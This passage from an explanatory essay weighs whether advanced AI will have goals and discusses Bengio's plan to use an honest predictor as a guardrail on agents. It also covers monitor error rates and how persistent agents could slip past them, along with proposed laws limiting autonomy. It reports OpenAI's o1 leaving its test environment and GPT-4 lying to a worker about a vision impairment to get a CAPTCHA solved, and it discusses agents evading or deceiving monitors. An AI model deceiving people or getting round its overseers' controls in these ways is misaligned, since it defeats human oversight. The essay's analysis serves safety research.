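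| **Carlsmith** | His argument for risk doesn't apply to it | Planning is useful and may arise from training | 80% for strong incentives, if feasible by 2070 |
| **Aguirre** | Largely, and it would be enough for most purposes | Companies are racing to build them | Expects them unless governments act |

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that tools can stay tools

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect companies to build agents partly because users and investors want them. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they also argue that engineers couldn't make a very capable AI turn out as a docile tool even if they wanted to. Developers grow an AI through training instead of designing its behaviour, and training it on harder problems makes it take more initiative.

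Yudkowsky and Soares's examples include OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test, and GPT-4, which told a worker it had a vision impairment to get him or her to solve a CAPTCHA. Both models were doing assigned tasks, so the examples are better evidence of resourcefulness than of independent goals. But resourcefulness is what Yudkowsky and Soares need to show for this argument, because a machine that finds its own way around obstacles is doing more than displaying options.

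If they are right, the conditional claim that an extremely capable AI without goals would be safe might be true, but no such AI would exist. They disagree most with Bengio on this point, because he thinks training can produce an AI that understands the world without wanting anything. Their evidence doesn't settle the question, because it comes from models trained to imitate people and then to get results through reinforcement learning, and Bengio's design excludes both kinds of training. Bengio doesn't have a large predictor to offer as evidence either. A good test would be to train one by his method and see whether it can solve hard scientific problems without showing signs of goals.

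If Bengio is right, a safe predictor could help control agents or replace some of them. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, trying to build one would produce another dangerous agent once the system became capable enough, so governments would have to stop the development of such systems altogether.

### Using a predictor to check agents

Bengio's most immediate goal is to use an honest predictor as a guardrail that checks an agent's proposed actions. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. The predictor would forecast what the patch might do, while separate controls verify it and limit what the agent can change.

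Using a non-agentic AI to monitor agents relies on the conditional claim, because the monitor must have no reason to side with the agent. In his 2025 talk, Bengio compared the agent to a prisoner and the monitor to a prison guard who holds the keys. Companies already use AI monitors, but he thinks very capable agents will eventually get past weak ones, and that a monitor made from a leading agent might itself deceive people. The monitor doesn't have to be an agent, because estimating the harm an action would do requires only a prediction.

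An honest guard can still make mistakes that a persistent agent could find. If the guard wrongly approves one in every 1,000 harmful actions, an agent that tries one harmful action has a 0.1% chance of success, but an agent that tries 1,000 different ones has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the errors are independent. Suspending the agent after ten rejections would cut that to about 1%. But if the guard also wrongly rejects 1% of harmless actions, an agent that takes 1,000 actions, all harmless, has a better than even chance of being suspended. The company would then be tempted to relax the rule.

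Blocking an action can also be more dangerous than withholding an answer. An agent that has moved half of a hospital's patient records to a new system can't safely stop there. Bengio and colleagues say that when the guardrail's decision is itself an action, the system needs a cautious action or policy to fall back on. The hospital's fallback might be to restore the old records, and somebody would have to prepare that before the agent started.

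#### Cost and late arrival

Bengio says developers could keep most of their current techniques and data. But a predictor used as a guard needs roughly the same level of understanding as the agent it monitors, so one for the most capable agents would have to be very large. According to the summary of Wiblin's interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists by April 2026, and a predictor on the scale of the leading models would cost billions. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that the governments of Canada and Germany have since given LawZero CAN$300 million. That is a large sum for a non-profit, but only about a tenth of the cost of a $2 billion training run.

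Wiblin asked why no leading company had paid to try the method, if it might produce more capable AI as well as safer AI. Bengio answered that companies didn't yet understand the idea, because he hadn't published the mathematics, and that they were too busy keeping up with one another to try a different approach. LawZero published the mathematics in July, so the longer companies go without trying the method, the less likely it is that they simply don't understand it. Wiblin suggested that a company that was losing the race might gamble on the new method, which Bengio found plausible.

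The predictor might also arrive too late. Bengio said in April that a stronger demonstration would take another year or two of engineering. At METR's estimated rate, the length of task that agents can complete would grow about a hundredfold in two years. By then, companies may have used their existing agents to design the next ones. Bengio calls letting an untrusted AI do this the most dangerous bet the industry is on course to make. He answers the timing objection by saying that the stakes justify trying even without a guarantee, which is a good reason to fund the work but gives no reason to expect it to finish in time.

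### Building agents from an honest predictor

A guardrail leaves an untrustworthy agent in place, so Bengio also wants to build a trustworthy one. He told Wiblin that you can ask an honest predictor how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then choose actions based on the answers. The earlier newsletter example used the same loop to turn a predictor into an agent, but without the safety goal.

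How the program uses the answers is important. Suppose a company wants to install a software patch by tonight:

| Action | Chance of meeting the deadline | Chance of no serious damage | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install it now | 95% | 96% | 91% |
| Test it first | 60% | 99.9% | 60% |

The last column is correct only if the two chances are independent. A program that picked the action with the highest chance of achieving both goals would install the patch now and accept a 4% risk of serious damage, because it would give meeting the deadline the same weight as safety. If the program first ruled out every action with more than a 1% risk of damage, it would test the patch. A safe agent of this kind therefore needs a limit on the risk of harm that applies no matter how much an action improves the chance of success.

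As with the newsletter program, people could read this agent's goal. LawZero wants any agency to be in "explicit, auditable scaffolding code", so an auditor could also check that the 1% limit applies to every action.

Bengio said in April that the mathematics behind the predictor's safety could be reused for an agent if developers also changed how they trained the predictor. But the safety proof he and his colleagues published in July doesn't cover agents built on the predictor, and they list a safety case for such agents as future work. That case may be difficult to make, because the proof relies on harmful errors being rare and unlikely to line up by chance, but an agent that searches thousands of possible actions for the one with the best score may well pick an action because the predictor has misjudged it.

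This plan is compatible with the conditional claim but gets little support from it. A predictor without goals may be safe, but the agent would have a goal. Its safety would depend on the limit in its code, the accuracy of the predictor, and the honesty of whoever controls both. Bengio acknowledged to Wiblin that somebody who wants AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail.

### Rules to keep AI non-agentic

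People who say that AI should stay non-agentic are recommending this rather than predicting it, and most of them do so because they expect AI to become agentic. Bengio, in *Podcast with Yoshua Bengio on why AI labs are playing dice*, said that building superior machines that follow their own wishes should be a crime, as cloning humans is. He would have little reason to ask for such a law if he thought nobody would build them. So sceptics can't cite him, Aguirre or Tegmark as evidence that advanced AI will have no goals, even though all three think people could get much of what they want without agents.

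Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* has the most detailed proposal. Governments would cap the computation used to train an AI system at 10^27 operations, and the computation used to run it at 10^20 operations per second. Below those caps, the rules would get stricter as a system combined more autonomy, generality and intelligence. A developer whose system was high in all three would be strictly liable for the harm it did, meaning a victim wouldn't have to prove carelessness. A company could avoid much of this burden by leaving out one of the three, for example by selling a very intelligent, general system that doesn't act by itself.

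Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face oppose fully autonomous agents but would allow agents that stay under some human control. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) sorts systems into five levels by how much control people give up, from programs whose next step doesn't depend on the model's output to systems that write and run new code by themselves. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risks to people grow with each level. Their case doesn't depend on instrumental convergence, since an agent that doesn't try to survive can still leak private data or act on a false belief. It is therefore a good argument against full autonomy even for readers who find AI takeover far-fetched.

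#### What the law restricts

The best-known AI laws don't go nearly as far. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The risks it lists include a model evading its developer's control, but the law doesn't limit how autonomous a model may be.

The European Union's AI Act comes a little closer. It defines AI systems as having varying levels of autonomy, and it will require systems for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit to be designed so that people can oversee and stop them. The oversight must be proportionate to the risk and the level of autonomy, so a company can sell a very autonomous system if it provides enough oversight. Canada's proposed AI law, which Bengio welcomed in his post as a step in the right direction, lapsed in Parliament in January 2025.

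These laws may make agents safer, but they provide almost no evidence that advanced AI will have no goals, because a developer can comply with them and still build an agent.

#### Rivals who break the rules

A ban would also have to stop companies and countries that gain by ignoring it. Suppose an agent would earn a company an extra $10 billion, the fine for building one is $20 billion, and there is a 30% chance that the authorities find out. The expected fine is $6 billion, so a company that cares only about money would build the agent. A chance of detection above 50% would make building it unprofitable. A government that wants a military advantage may not face a fine.

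Bengio describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side cuts corners because it expects the others to, and everyone ends up worse off. He proposes a treaty, at first between a group of democratic countries. They would agree to develop advanced AI only in a safe way, not to use it to dominate others, and to share its benefits. The treaty would still allow agents with a strong enough safety case.

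Bengio and colleagues hoped in 2025 that a safe alternative would make such agreements easier, because countries would have less to give up. If agents are worth $10 billion to the company but only $2 billion more than a good predictor, the expected $6 billion fine is enough to deter it. The hope is sensible where predictors can do most of what agents would do, as in scientific research. It is weaker where agents' value comes from speed or replacing an employee.

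#### Deciding what counts as an agent

A law against agents has to define what an agent is. Agency comes in degrees, as Fornasiere and colleagues point out, so any legal limit would be somewhat arbitrary. Speed limits are arbitrary too, so that alone isn't a serious objection. The bigger problem is that nobody can measure autonomy as well as a speed camera measures a car's speed. If a law banned systems from taking more than 50 actions without approval, for example, a company could pay somebody to click "approve" after every 50 without reading anything.

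A commenter on a forum post about the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues raised a harder problem. A classifier trained to sort chess moves by quality has no goals by the paper's test, but it would become a player as soon as somebody used it to play the top-rated move. The same network would then be legal or illegal depending on how it was used. A regulator could license the whole system, including the scaffold, but the network's developer may not know what scaffolds its customers will build.

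Aguirre's caps avoid much of this difficulty because regulators can count chips and estimate how much computing a company has done. But regulators can't tell from computing power whether a system has goals, so the caps could allow a small agent and might block a predictor large enough to guard the most powerful agents.
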